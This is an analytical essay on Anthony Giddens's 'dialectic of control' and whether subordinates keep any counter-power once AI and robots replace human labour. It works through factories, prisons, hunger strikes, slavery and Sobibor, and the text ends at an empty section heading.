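# Giddens's dialectic of control and the replacement of human labor by AI

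## Giddens's claim and the question AI raises

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens used the term "dialectic of control" for his claim that people in subordinate positions always have some resources with which to influence those above them, because nobody can rule without the active compliance of the ruled. A manager needs workers to do their jobs, and a government needs officials to administer and citizens to pay taxes, so workers, officials and citizens all have something to withhold. Giddens developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, when a superior who lost one group's compliance usually had to get it from another. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that. If machines can do the work, the administration and the fighting, a superior could get the results without anyone's compliance, and it is unclear how much influence subordinates would then keep. Some writers on AI expect this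 to lead to the gradual disempowerment of humanity as a whole. Others think that people's influence over institutions never depended on their usefulness alone.

Giddens, born in London in 1938, taught at Leicester and Cambridge and directed the London School of Economics from 1997 to 2003. He published *The Third Way*, on centre-left politics, in 1998 and entered the House of Lords in 2004. The dialectic of control belongs to his earlier, more abstract theory of structuration, whose main text is *The Constitution of Society* (1984).

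### Structures and the people who keep them going

Giddens developed structuration theory to settle an old dispute among sociologists. Functionalists and structuralists gave the social whole priority over its members, and many sociologists pictured structure as something outside people that holds them in place, like the girders of a building. Interpretative sociologists began from the experience of individuals and said little about constraint. Giddens thought that structure and individual action belong together and that both camps had separated them. He thought sociologists should study social practices, the things people do repeatedly in recognizably the same way, such as queuing, paying rent or clocking in at eight. A social structure consists of the rules and resources that people draw on in these practices. It exists only in the practices themselves and in people's memory of how to carry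 them on.

Giddens's favorite illustration is language. Someone who speaks English correctly uses the rules of grammar to produce a sentence and, without intending to, helps keep English in existence. Giddens calls this the duality of structure, meaning that rules are both the means and the result of people's actions. He thought the comparison with society had limits, because speakers of a language share more or less the same rules, whereas people occupy very different places in a society and affect it to very different degrees. But the basic idea still applies. As Giddens had already argued in *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976), society differs from nature because its members make it, and they remake it, though never from nothing, every time they deal with one another.

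On this view, a firm or a state exists only through the people who keep doing what it requires, including those at the bottom. Giddens calls it a truism that a society would cease to exist if all its agents disappeared, but he also says that its existence does not depend on what any particular individual does. English, for example, would survive if one village stopped speaking it. The theory of structuration does not specify how many people an institution needs, or which ones, so it does not guarantee that those at the bottom will always matter.

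### Agents, power and resources

Giddens uses "agent" to mean anyone who could have acted otherwise and whose action makes a difference to what happens, rather than in the common sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The definition does not require intention. One of his examples in *The Constitution of Society* is a person who flicks a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is still something the person did. If the prowler then runs into a policeman and spends a year in jail, that is a consequence of the act, but too much else had to happen for it to count as the person's own doing.

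The definition also covers people under heavy constraint. A shop assistant who refuses a refund and says "I have no choice" is still acting, and so is someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber. Giddens contrasts having no choice in this sense with merely reacting, as when someone blinks because something moves quickly near their eyes. A person stops being an agent only when they lose the capability to make any difference, as a patient does under general anesthetic.

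In its broadest sense, power for Giddens is transformative capacity, the ability to intervene in events and alter them. A child who wakes the whole house at three in the morning has it, whether or not she wanted to wake anyone. Many theorists define power more narrowly, as the ability to get the outcome one wants. By Giddens's definition every agent has power, but the difference an agent can make may be one that no superior would notice. In *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), he ties being human to being an agent, and being an agent to having power, but immediately adds that such a universal sense of the word needs a good deal of refinement before it is useful in research on actual societies.

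Giddens distinguishes two kinds of resource, both of them media through which people exercise power. Allocative resources are command over material things, like a landlord's over a building or a farmer's over soil and seed. Authoritative resources are command over the activities of people. A head teacher who draws up the timetable, for example, decides where nine hundred children will be at ten o'clock on Tuesday without needing to own the school or anything in it. For Giddens, neither kind of resource has any effect until somebody draws on it. The head teacher can do so only with the cooperation of staff and pupils, who could ignore the timetable.

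Giddens declined to rank allocative and authoritative resources. He read Marx as making material production the basis of everything else in history, and he thought no theory of that sort was defensible. Wealth often comes from organization, because rulers who collect and store information about their subjects can coordinate them to produce a surplus. But he was just as unwilling to make authoritative resources the foundation. He was interested in how the two kinds of resources combine, which is also what automation affects.

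On this account, any lasting social arrangement contains relations of autonomy and dependence. The more autonomous party is the superior and the less autonomous party is the subordinate. Either may be a person, a group or an organization. A subordinate that can influence a superior has counter-power.

### A factory with and without its workers

In a shoe factory with four hundred employees, the owner's allocative resources are the building, the machines and the leather. The owner's authoritative resource is the right to tell the employees what to do during working hours. Giddens himself uses the industrial firm as an example. A large corporation has a great deal of both kinds of resource, but what any one person at the top can do with them depends on whether other people comply. He is therefore inclined to believe executives, at least in part, when they complain of how little they can achieve.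 He also observes that managers in modern industry cannot use violence on their workers, and that much of management derives from this fact.

So the shoe manufacturer pays, supervises, coaxes and threatens dismissal. The workers can resist all of these. They can slow down, or follow the rule book so literally that production stalls. They can hide a quicker way of stitching a sole, leave for a competitor, or strike. An owner who has promised two thousand pairs by Friday has to give some thought to their mood, even if they are docile and the town has few jobs.

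Suppose the owner now installs machines that cut and stitch, and keeps sixty people. The other three hundred and forty no longer have work to withhold. The sixty may well have more power than before. If only a dozen of them know how to repair the line, those twelve can stop it. Partial automation changes which workers the owner relies on, and some of them can gain power as a result.

The last step is different in kind. An AI system plans production, orders leather, finds faults and negotiates with buyers, while robots do the repairs. Nobody works in the factory any more, so nobody can strike there, and whatever the former workers do at the gate, the line keeps running. In Giddens's vocabulary, an authoritative resource has turned into an allocative one: where the owner once directed the activity of four hundred people, the owner now has a set of things that produce the same shoes. Things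 break down and wear out, but they do not bargain. (Giddens remarks in passing that not all agents are human beings. If an AI system able to run a factory were an agent too, the owner might have a new subordinate to reckon with. That alone would give the four hundred nothing back.)

An owner who automates one factory still depends on other people. The owner needs police to keep trespassers out, courts to enforce contracts, drivers, and customers with money to spend, some of whom may be the people who used to stitch the shoes. According to structuration theory, the factory also belongs to the owner only as long as enough people treat it as the owner's, including the dismissed workers who stay outside its fence. The former workers may therefore have power over the owner outside the factory, for instance in an election that decides how the town taxes robots and unused land.

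The difficult case is one in which machines also replace guards, clerks and drivers, and owners sell mainly to other owners of automated firms. Machines could then also replace people in each role to which the workers' counter-power might have moved. How far AI will go in this direction is an empirical question. The fully automated society is a limiting case, useful because it removes the kinds of reliance that ordinarily keep the powerful attentive to everyone else.

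### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about such a future comes from treating three questions as one: whether people remain agents, whether they keep influence over their superiors, and whether they are well treated.

Even if machines did every job, people would still have agency in Giddens's sense, which requires only that a person could have acted otherwise and that the action made some difference. The dismissed stitcher can still dig the garden, argue with the neighbors and startle a prowler by turning on a light. Assuring people who worry about AI that human beings will always have agency is therefore correct on this definition, but it does not address their worry.

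A subordinate's influence can vary from one superior to another. The stitcher may have lost all influence over the factory owner but still have a vote that the town council takes seriously. Influence also comes in degrees. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique* (1984), a later passage from the same book, Giddens maintains that the dialectic of control operates in every power struggle, but he grants in the same sentence that what subordinates can do with their resources differs very substantially between settings. This leaves room for cases in which they can do almost nothing with them. He grounds the dialectic partly in the nature of agency and partly in the superior's need for compliance. A machine that stitches shoes does not change what an agent is, but it does change whom the owner relies on, so AI bears far more directly on the need for compliance than on the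 nature of agency.

Good treatment is different from influence, though people often want influence in order to be treated well. The shoe manufacturer might give all four hundred workers a pension for life, out of conscience or fear of a bad name. They would then live better than they did at the stitching benches but have no say in anything the factory does. Workers can also have influence and still be treated badly. A workforce strong enough to stop production may use its strength to win higher wages and go on breathing solvent fumes for another twenty years. Unlike these workers, the pensioners would have no way to respond if the owner died and the heirs decided that the payments were too generous.

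## What the dialectic of control says, premise by premise

Giddens stated the dialectic of control at least four times between 1979 and 1985, never at great length, and did not set out his argument in steps. *Sketch for a Social Theory of the Dialectic of Control* (2018), a conference paper, observes that sociologists have discussed the notion for decades without systematically developing its implications. Giddens's wording also changed from one text to the next, and so did the reason for believing the claim. Small differences in wording matter here because AI affects some of these reasons but not others.

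### From 1979 to 1985

The earliest of the four texts is *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979), a collection of essays in which Giddens describes power relations as relations of autonomy and dependence. He adds, in a sentence quoted in the blog essay *Power and Agency* (2012), that "even the most autonomous agent is in some degree dependent" and that the most dependent party keeps some autonomy. He thus claims that the superior depends on somebody and that the subordinate has some room to act, but he does not derive either claim from the other.

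In the 1979 version, as Dickie-Clark (1984) summarizes it in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, one partner in a power relationship almost always has more power than the other, but the weaker partner almost never has none, with the possible exception of someone in a strait-jacket. Dickie-Clark also reports that Giddens's 1979 book ties domination, his narrower sense of power, to outcomes that a person can reach only through the agency of others. Giddens therefore already had the materials for his 1985 argument in 1979, though they appear some fifty pages before his longest discussion of the dialectic.

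In a 1982 essay on power and class, Giddens applied the idea to factory work. He argued that power and domination are logically tied to the concepts of action and structure. He criticized Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist account of how managers took the planning of work away from craftsmen and left them with simple tasks. Giddens thought Braverman had neglected how workers responded. He cites a history of the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts, where molders walked out in 1911 rather than let an expert time them with a stopwatch.

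The broadest version is in *The Constitution of Society*, where Giddens writes that "all forms of dependence offer some resources" with which subordinates can influence their superiors. This covers far more than employment. A newborn baby, for example, depends entirely on its parents and neither works for them nor follows instructions, but it can still get them out of bed at night. Giddens offers no separate argument for the claim. It ends a short discussion of action and power, just after he rejects the idea that domination turns people into docile automata, so readers will naturally assume it rests on the nature of agency.

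A year later, in *The Nation-State and Violence*, Giddens gives a reason for the claim. He writes that however great the superiors' control, their power "presumes the active compliance of others", and those others can therefore adopt strategies and apply sanctions of their own. The subordinates' influence now rests on something the superior lacks. This explains more than the 1984 sentence but applies to fewer cases. The baby's parents do not rule through the baby's compliance, so the 1985 reason cannot explain the baby's hold over them. Giddens seems to have seen no change, since in the same passage he says that the dialectic of control connects directly back to human agency and then rests it on compliance.

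### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the 1985 argument has four premises:

1. An agent can act otherwise.
2. Subordinates are agents.
3. The superior's power needs the subordinates' compliance.
4. Withholding that compliance costs the superior something.

Giddens concludes that subordinates have some counter-power. Compliance means doing whatever the superior's plans require, whether working, fighting, administering, paying or simply obeying. Giddens doesn't state the fourth premise, that the superior loses something when subordinates refuse to comply, but he needs it because otherwise a refusal would give the superior no reason to change course.

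The argument would also fail without the premises about agency. A miller needs the river to run a watermill and loses money in a dry summer, but the river has no counter-power because it could not have flowed otherwise. A gardener who lives beside the mill can act otherwise, but if the miller wants nothing from the gardener, then under the argument the gardener has no counter-power over the miller either.

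The premise that an agent can act otherwise is a definition, so observation cannot refute it. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Giddens on agents and structures* (2012), quotes the 1979 wording, which defines action as a "stream of actual or contemplated causal interventions" by bodily beings in the world. *The Constitution of Society* adds that refraining from an intervention also counts as action. A docker who leaves a crate on the quay is therefore acting, as is one who lifts it. If refraining did not count, withholding compliance would not be an exercise of power. In *Action, structure, power* (1982), Giddens complained that philosophers such as Donald Davidson concentrated on a different problem, whether a person whose movement fits four descriptions has done four things or one. He found the problem of some interest but thought it confined philosophers to how actors produce their actions.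 The dialectic of control is concerned with how an action affects other people.

The premise that subordinates are agents is almost as safe. In 1979 Giddens wrote that Talcott Parsons, the leading American functionalist, had made people into "cultural dopes", and that the French Marxist Louis Althusser had made them into structural dopes of even greater mediocrity. Giddens holds that people know a great deal about the conditions and consequences of what they do, and that they can learn about and use any social mechanism that sociologists identify. A clerk may work out, without reading any sociology, that the office cannot close its accounts in March without her. There are marginal cases, such as an unconscious patient, but a superior does not have to persuade or threaten someone who cannot act at all, and can just move the body.

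Unlike a definition, the claim that a superior needs compliance can be true of one superior and false of another, or true one year and false the next. In 1985 Giddens describes control as the attempt of some agents to achieve and maintain the compliance of others, which makes control without compliance impossible. But in 1984 he had defined control as the capability to influence the circumstances in which others act. Suppose a landowner dams a stream and dries out the fields of twenty farmers below the dam. The landowner controls the farmers by the 1984 definition but not by the 1985 description, having asked them to do nothing. The farmers lose their crops either way. Their position improves only if the landowner also wants something from them, such as their labor at harvest, because they can then retaliate for the dam by withholding it.

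A related difficulty concerns organizations. In *Giddens on agents and structures*, Little asks whether IBM is simply a large set of interactions among people or a lasting arrangement of tasks and authority, and he finds Giddens unclear. If IBM consists only of what people do, it cannot exist without people, and its directors will always need somebody's compliance. If it is an arrangement of tasks that people happen to carry out, machines could carry out some of them and perhaps all. Structuration theory leans toward the first answer. But a payroll clerk's counter-power depends on whether the clerk or a program will run the payroll next month, and no theory of what a corporation is can settle that.

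The last premise, that a superior loses something when a subordinate withholds compliance, is also an empirical claim. If a café's only waiter walks out at eight on a Saturday evening, the owner loses the night's takings, but if he leaves on a quiet Monday when the owner has ten applications in a drawer, the owner loses an hour. The café needs a waiter on both days, but on the Monday the owner can easily replace this one. How much a superior loses from a refusal depends on the superior's alternatives, and sociologists and economists have tried to measure that loss.

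Each of the ten applicants is a substitute, meaning someone or something that provides what a superior used to get from a subordinate. A human substitute reduces what the superior loses when one person refuses, but the superior still needs somebody. The new waiter can walk out too, and all the waiters in town could walk out together. A mechanical substitute can remove that need, at least for a particular task. If customers take their plates from a conveyor belt, the owner does not need any waiter to comply. Neither kind of substitute affects the first two premises. Anyone who argues that AI will end people's counter-power therefore has to show that superiors will stop needing compliance, or that they will stop losing anything when people refuse it.

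### Scope, intensity and effort-bargains

How much compliance superiors need depends partly on how much they are trying to control. Giddens distinguishes the scope of control, which is the range of subordinates' activities that a superior can direct, from its intensity, which is the sanctions a superior can use to get compliance, up to the power of life and death. A superior can have much of one and little of the other. Many traditional rulers could have a peasant killed for disobedience but had no regular way to influence the peasant's daily activities. A warehouse manager may direct almost every movement of the packers for eight hours, but can do little worse than dismiss them and usually has no say over their evenings. The scope of modern states' control has become very wide, reaching into the most intimate parts of daily life, and Giddens sees this as part of the reason they have to respond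 to their citizens.

Giddens argues that the more superiors' control depends on a wide scope of power, the more shifting and potentially volatile the organization is likely to be. The four premises suggest that wider control can give subordinates more counter-power because it demands more things they can withhold. Peasants who owe a ruler only a yearly tax in grain have one thing to withhold, while prison inmates have six if the governor wants them to get up at six, wash, line up, work in the laundry, keep their voices down and return to their cells at eight.

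Prisons and asylums are Giddens's own examples. He says the research on them is full of "effort-bargains" that the staff have to strike with inmates to make their rule effective. The phrase comes from the study of industry, where it means the often unspoken understanding of how much effort an employer gets for a given wage. In a prison, two officers might have charge of a wing of sixty men. They have the keys and can report anyone for punishment, but they cannot carry sixty men to their cells. So they overlook some tobacco and an extra ten minutes of television. In return, the men go back to their cells when the bell rings, and the older ones stop the younger ones from fighting. If the officers enforced every rule, they would spend the shift filling in forms and might provoke a riot.

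A bargain of this kind can leave both sides with more power than they had. *Power and Agency* stresses that Giddens did not treat power as a fixed quantity, where one party can gain only what the other loses. The officers get a wing they can run and the inmates get some say in how they spend the evening, whereas a riot leaves both with less power.

Subordinates' bargaining power also depends on what their superior wants from them, so a superior can weaken them by asking for less. If a prison governor wants only to keep the inmates inside, walls are mostly enough, and automatic locks and a hatch for meals could take care of much of the rest. The governor would then give up on the laundry, the workshop and the orderly line. The inmates would have less to bargain with, because there would be very little left for them to refuse, and their lives would probably be worse.

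Most superiors want more than that, and have to choose how to get it. For Giddens, every strategy of control prompts counter-strategies. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* describes a range of management strategies that goes back to the economist Andrew Friedman. Under direct control, at one end of the range, managers keep knowledge of the work to themselves and separate planning from execution. Under responsible autonomy, at the other end, workers have wide leeway to use their own skill. Workers can respond to direct control by working to rule, and to responsible autonomy by no longer volunteering what they know. Switching strategies changes what workers can hold back, but they can hold back something as long as the manager needs their work.

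Often, though, nobody withholds anything. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper on how researchers in human–computer interaction should study work, recalls the sociologist Michael Burawoy's argument that workers' consent grows out of negotiations and routines that align their interests with the firm's. Burawoy did not think managers had to deceive anyone for this to happen. Strategies of control can even produce what looks like workers' own participation and autonomy. This limits what Giddens's conclusion means but does not refute him, since he thought that power is typically most intense and durable when it operates silently through repeated practices. People have counter-power if they can cause trouble for those who control them by refusing to cooperate. They may have it for years without noticing, or without finding anything they would want to use it for.

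### Hegel's master and slave

Giddens connects his argument to the master and slave in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He quotes Hegel's remark that self-consciousness finds its satisfaction only in another self-consciousness. The remark comes from a discussion of desire shortly before the master and slave appear, but it also applies to them.

Hegel's story begins with two self-conscious beings, each of whom wants the other to recognize it as independent. They fight, and each risks its life to prove that it values its independence more than its life. If either died, the survivor would have no one to recognize it. Instead, one gives in out of fear and becomes the other's slave. The slave now works on things and the master enjoys them. The slave also recognizes the master, but the master does not regard him as an equal and the slave is not free to refuse, so this is not the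 recognition the master fought for. The slave has felt the fear of death and learned to hold his own desires in check. In the things he has shaped by his work, he comes to see that he has a mind of his own.

Hegel's master needs the slave for recognition as well as for work. Giddens keeps the idea that a master depends on the person he dominates. He drops what he calls Hegel's grandiose pretensions, the philosophy of history in which such episodes lead toward a final goal. In the version he keeps, even the weakest and most oppressed can carve out spheres of autonomy.

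Giddens also changes what the subordinate gains, though he does not mention it. In Hegel's passage, the slave never slows down or bargains, and the master treats him no better at the end. The slave gains a new understanding of himself. Giddens's subordinates gain something from the superior, like the inmates with their extra ten minutes. His version is closer to a labor dispute than Hegel's, so it depends more on the superior's need for what the subordinates do.

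Giddens's stated reason also leaves out recognition. It covers only compliance, and people can comply with someone they despise. This omission matters when a machine can do the slave's work, because on Hegel's account the master would still want recognition from another self-conscious being. It is doubtful that this would help the former slave much, since the master found the slave's recognition disappointing and could seek it from other masters. But some superiors want their own subordinates to look up to them, as many rulers have, and those subordinates could still withhold their admiration.

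### What the superior still needs

The four premises support only the conditional claim that subordinates have counter-power as long as the superior needs something they can withhold. Giddens often claims more. He writes of "all" forms of dependence, and in the 1985 passage he makes no exception for superiors with very great control. Defending this stronger claim requires a reason that does not depend on the superior needing the subordinates' compliance, and agency alone is not enough. The farmers below the dam exercise agency when they plant beans that need less water or move away, but the landowner may never hear of it.

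One could also defend the word "all" by definition. If a relation of power exists only where one party seeks another's compliance, then every relation of power is two-way, and the farmers are not a counterexample because the landowner has no such relation with them. This definition is consistent, and the 1985 description of control suggests it. But it keeps the claim true by excluding people who depend on someone who wants nothing from them, and they badly need counter-power.

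The condition can be met even when a superior, like the owner of the automated shoe factory, doesn't need labor, because he can need other things. A landowner who buys a harvester no longer needs the farmers to bring in the crop, but he may still want their votes for his nephew, and he still wants them to leave his dam alone. Giddens wrote as though some need of this kind would always remain. His argument doesn't guarantee that, although such a need usually did remain in the factories, prisons and states he had in mind.

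## Having some power and having enough

Even a superior who needs something from subordinates may need so little that a refusal hardly matters. For example, a prisoner who dawdles on the way back to his cell makes an officer finish the shift ten minutes late, but the officer will lock him up at the same hour the next day under the same rules. Subordinates have minimal counter-power if they can make some difference to a superior, and effective counter-power if they can make enough difference to change how the superior treats them.

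Giddens can derive minimal counter-power almost from his definition of an agent alone. If a superior is trying to direct someone who could act otherwise, a refusal causes the superior at least the trouble of repeating the order or dragging that person along. But how much trouble it causes doesn't follow from the definition. Giddens (1982), in *Power, the dialectic of control*, does not try to substantiate the logical tie he sees between power and action. In any case, such a tie would hold equally for a miners' union in a cold winter and for one man in a punishment cell, so it cannot explain why the miners get a raise and the man does not get a blanket. Explaining that requires facts about mines and prisons, namely what the superior would lose through a refusal, by giving in, and by breaking the refusal or doing without the subordinate's cooperation.

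### Confinement, hunger strikes, slavery and the camps

Giddens allowed one exception. In *Action, structure, power*, he writes that the weak can turn their weakness back against the powerful, and that only a person "kept totally confined and controlled" takes no part in the dialectic of control. The criminologist Ben Crewe quotes the remark in *Power, Adaptation and Resistance in a Late-Modern Men's Prison* (2007). The exception is odd because Giddens rests the dialectic on agency. A woman strapped to a bed in a locked ward can still refuse to answer a question, and Giddens counts refraining as action. If she is still an agent, then an agent can lack counter-power. If the straps have ended her agency, then the exception covers hardly anybody, and Giddens's view implies that even a man who has spent nine years in solitary confinement has some power over his jailers.

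How much power a prisoner has depends on what his captors want. If an interrogator wants names, the prisoner can withhold them for as long as he can bear it. A government that only wants him out of the way needs nothing he can withhold. He can still keep the guard awake by shouting all night, at least until he is moved to a cell with thicker walls. *Transcending the Carceral Archipelago* (Green, 2015), a defense of Giddens addressed to criminologists, cites Giddens's view that "complete and austere institutions" are the exception in modern societies. That may well be right, but it describes how people happen to run modern societies, and it could stop being true.

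Some hunger strikers, though also confined, have had far more influence than this. The authorities usually need prisoners not to die in their custody, so refusing food gives a prisoner leverage unless the authorities can feed her by force. In July 1909 the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in Holloway prison, and the government released her after ninety-one hours. By the autumn, prison doctors were feeding other suffragettes through tubes, which kept them alive without their cooperation. But force-feeding caused such an outcry that in 1913 Parliament passed a law allowing prisons to release weakened strikers and take them back once they had recovered.

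In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in Northern Ireland. Margaret Thatcher's government refused their demands during the strike, but within days of its end it let prisoners wear their own clothes, which had been one of the demands. A hunger strike can change how a prison treats people, but prisoners may die in the process, and it works only if the government, or somebody whose opinion the government cares about, would mind their deaths.

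Slaveholders needed hard daily work, some of it skilled, from the people they enslaved, and they also counted those people as wealth. An enslaved field hand in the American South could work slowly, break a hoe, feign illness or hide in the woods for a week during the harvest. An escape to the North cost the owner the price of a worker. Planters made some concessions to get the work done. On many rice plantations in South Carolina and Georgia, they set a fixed task for the day, and people who finished early had the remaining hours for themselves.

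In his 1845 autobiography, Frederick Douglass recalled how, at about sixteen, he fought off Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer known for breaking the will of slaves. Covey never whipped him again. Douglass thought Covey did not hand him over to the authorities because news that a boy had stood up to him would have ruined his reputation. Douglass's counter-power stopped Covey's whippings but did not change the law that made him property, and he remained a slave for four more years.

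The inmates of an extermination camp had almost nothing to bargain with. The SS built Sobibor, in German-occupied Poland, to kill the Jews it deported there, and it killed most of them within hours of their arrival. It needed them to walk from the train to the gas chambers without panic, so the guards told them they had reached a transit camp and had to shower. Those who realized this was a lie could refuse to walk, but the guards would then beat or shoot them. A refusal might delay the SS by a few minutes, but it could not stop the SS from killing them. A hunger strike would also have been useless, because the SS wanted them dead.

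At Sobibor, the SS kept several hundred prisoners alive to sort clothes and maintain the camp, and it could replace any of them from the next train. In October 1943 these prisoners killed nearly a dozen of the camp's staff, and about three hundred escaped. The revolt saved the about fifty who survived the war, but by then the SS had murdered at least 167,000 people at the camp. Giddens's claim that the dialectic of control always operates in power struggles is true of the people on the platform only in the minimal sense.

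### What resistance gained at Wellingborough

Most prisons want much more from their inmates, which should make them a favorable case for Giddens. Crewe spent ten months doing fieldwork at Wellingborough, a medium-security training prison in England that held about 520 men. He had his own keys and could go anywhere unaccompanied. For three months he mainly watched and talked to people, and he recorded about 300 hours of interviews with 72 prisoners and 20 staff. He already knew half of the prisoners he interviewed from his time on the wings, and he picked the rest at random so that the more outgoing men would not dominate. He held the interviews in a private office because he was looking for resistance that prisoners hid from staff. He followed the political scientist James Scott, who argued that the deference people show their superiors in public is poor evidence of what they think or do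 elsewhere.

Open defiance was rare, though the staff seldom used force. Since 1995 prisoners had been able to earn a television, extra visits and more spending money by good behavior, and they could lose them again. One man said that the system only gave people things it could take away. Reports by officers, psychologists and probation staff also affected how soon a prisoner got out.

Crewe sorted the prisoners by their reasons for complying. Around one in five were committed to the prison's aims, most of them former addicts who thought they deserved their sentence and wanted to change. About half complied because they saw no point in resisting or wanted the rewards. Around one in fifteen obeyed without caring much about the rewards. They were content with some tobacco, a job and a cell, and were afraid of the drugs outside. One of them asked how a prison could have power over a man who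 was in no rush to leave. He had a point, but wanting nothing from the prison didn't give him any influence over it, and Crewe found that men like him hardly tried to exert any.

The remaining quarter pretended to comply and resisted in secret. They dealt drugs, stole from the kitchens and workshops, set off fire alarms and disabled windows. One felt nothing for his victims but told a planning meeting that he would like to apologize to them, because he wanted a good report. Another argued that soy sauce was an ethnic product and that leaving it off the list of goods prisoners could buy was a race issue, and he got it added.

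A good performance might earn a prisoner an earlier release, which would matter a great deal to him. But he has to behave as the prison requires, at least on paper, and the next man faces the same requirements. Crewe reports no case in which theft or false alarms led managers to change a rule. Polite requests did not do much better. A man serving a life sentence asked for more visiting days around Christmas and gave up when a governor told him the schedule was fixed. Another, whose visits with his wife had fallen through several times for lack of staff, lost his temper in the hope of getting to see a governor. He accepted that the prison had to punish him, although the staff agreed that it had a duty to maintain prisoners' relationships.

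The results were so meager partly because the prisoners had most influence over the officers, who could do least for them. One prisoner recalled that he and an officer did each other favors, which got him the run of the landing, an effort-bargain of the kind Giddens describes. But officers could not decide when a prisoner went home. Managers, psychologists and probation staff made or shaped those decisions, and they presumably depended less on prisoners to keep the wing quiet in the evening.

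Wellingborough is only one prison, and Crewe notes that prisoners in high-security units could be far more defiant, staging dirty protests and filing lawsuits. He also warns that men who comply because they feel powerless may suddenly rebel. In 1990 prisoners rioted in many British prisons, and their counter-power was effective. Afterward the authorities improved sanitation and tried to end racism and brutality among staff. They also set out to reduce prisoners' counter-power by building smaller wings and installing more cameras, which made another riot harder to start.

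### Being able to do otherwise

Every man at Wellingborough could have acted otherwise, and so could the people on the platform at Sobibor. Some of Giddens's critics object that his definition of agency requires so little that people keep their agency under almost any oppression. Robert Archer (1999) makes this objection in *Structure, Agency and the Sociology of Education*, using the case of a junior school where he did five months of fieldwork. He draws on Margaret Archer, the sociologist who developed the best-known critique of Giddens on this subject. Government inspectors had found serious deficiencies at the school. Advisors from the local education authority then did their own inspection, and the head and deputy head saw the report half an hour before the school's governors did. The head and deputy could ask for factual corrections, but they could not dispute any of the advisors' judgments.

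Archer grants that both of the experienced teachers could have walked away, though doing so would have harmed their careers. He thinks it is dubious psychology to assume that people will always accept such harm, and he finds that the teachers' ability to do otherwise explains nothing about the case. Focusing on that ability might even hide what needs explaining, which is why they let judgments stand that they thought were wrong.

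He also argues that structures constrain people whatever they do. The penalty for walking away came from the relation between a school and the authority that oversees it, and any other head would have faced it too. In another of his examples, people looking for work in a slump can each write better applications, but if there are too few jobs, some of them will stay unemployed. Archer therefore treats structure as having effects of its own and outlasting the people who occupy its positions. He thinks Giddens cannot say how much of an outcome is due to the situation and how much to the people in it, because Giddens merges structure with what people do. *Giddens's Structuration Theory*, a thesis chapter, reports similar complaints from the sociologists Stewart Clegg and Derek Layder, who found that Giddens had little to say about how structures and institutions hold people back.

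Giddens answers that people with "no choice", like the shop assistant who refuses a refund, are still acting, because they have a reason for taking the only option they can accept. The thesis chapter applies this to a prisoner who has decided to obey because disobedience would bring degradation. Giddens does not deny that structures constrain people, and in his 1984 summary he counts structural constraint as one of several types. *The Individual as Product and Producer* quotes a passage in which he says there is "no sense in which structure 'determines' action" but adds that the constraints on people vary historically.

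This answer preserves a useful point. A threat works by giving somebody a reason to comply, so anyone who rules by threats has to keep them credible and worry about people who no longer care what happens to them. This helps to explain why a resigned prisoner may one day riot, and why the guards at Sobibor bothered to lie. It also allows us to admire people who refuse. But it would not have helped the deputy head get a judgment taken out of the report. Giddens and Archer agree that she could have left, and they would probably agree about what she would have lost by leaving. Whether she had effective counter-power depends on how that loss compares with what the authority would have lost if she had left, and Giddens's account of agency does not cover this.

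Green offers a bolder defense. He answers a complaint, which he traces to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, that Giddens fails to place people within networks of dependence and so cannot explain why some have more power than others. Green replies that Giddens deliberately separates power from resources. In his reading, power is the ability to act, and people always keep some of it. Resources can be hoarded, so studying domination means studying who has them. Green finds the same thought in Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism, which holds that freedom remains available even in the most dreadful circumstances. The position is consistent, but it turns every question about a prisoner's chances into a question about resources. And if people keep some power even in the worst places ever built, the fact that they keep it is no reason to expect decent treatment anywhere else.

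### Resources that everyone has

William Sewell, a social historian sympathetic to Giddens, thought Giddens had left the idea of a resource too vague. In *A Theory of Structure*, Sewell (1992) divides resources into nonhuman ones, such as land, factories and weapons, and human ones, such as strength, skill, knowledge and emotional commitments. He writes that all members of society control some of both, however destitute and oppressed they are. He regards this as part of what it means to think of human beings as agents.

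Taken literally, the claim is doubtful for nonhuman resources. A prisoner whose guards have taken even his clothes may not control a single object. (He still has his body, but Sewell lists physical strength among the human resources.) The claim is safer for human resources, since anyone who is conscious knows something, but how useful that knowledge is depends largely on other people.

Sewell's own theory explains why. He argues that things become resources through schemas, his term for shared ideas about how to use and value them. A stack of Hudson Bay blankets can keep many people warm. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, a chief could also gain prestige, marriage alliances and labor by giving the blankets away at a potlatch, a ceremonial feast. The same is true of skills. A carpenter at Sobibor might stay alive for as long as the SS wanted something built. Once it no longer did,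 his skill could not save him, though he was as good a carpenter as before.

Subordinates can sometimes turn this to their advantage, because people can apply a schema to situations it wasn't designed for. The prisoner who wanted soy sauce, for example, applied the prison's concern about racial discrimination to a shopping list. Sewell gives the example of a factory. Workers learn from its gates and time clocks that somebody else owns it, but, as Marx pointed out, they may also learn there that they produce things together. Since the results of such reinterpretations are hard to predict, a superior can never be quite sure which resources are harmless.

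Sewell is more explicit than Giddens that people differ enormously in how much agency they have. The owner of the largest art gallery in St. Louis, for example, shapes American taste much less than the owner of the largest in Los Angeles, and Chad's president has much less say over the global environment than Russia's. He also thinks agency is collective, because what people can do depends on their place in organizations and on their ability to coordinate with others. Five hundred prisoners with a little influence each do not automatically have a lot of influence together. At Wellingborough, the privilege scheme gave each man something of his own to lose, drugs divided the prisoners further, and the penalties for mutiny deterred anyone who might have organized a protest. The workers at Sobibor did organize, partly because they knew obedience would only postpone their deaths.

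## How dependence becomes bargaining power, and what a substitute does to it

Giddens's account of agency gives no way to compare how much a refusal harms each side, but the American sociologist Richard Emerson had already suggested one in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom. A foreman may have power over his crew but still take orders from the plant manager. Emerson therefore treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, each a person or a group, and traced each party's power to the other's dependence on it.

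### Dependence and power

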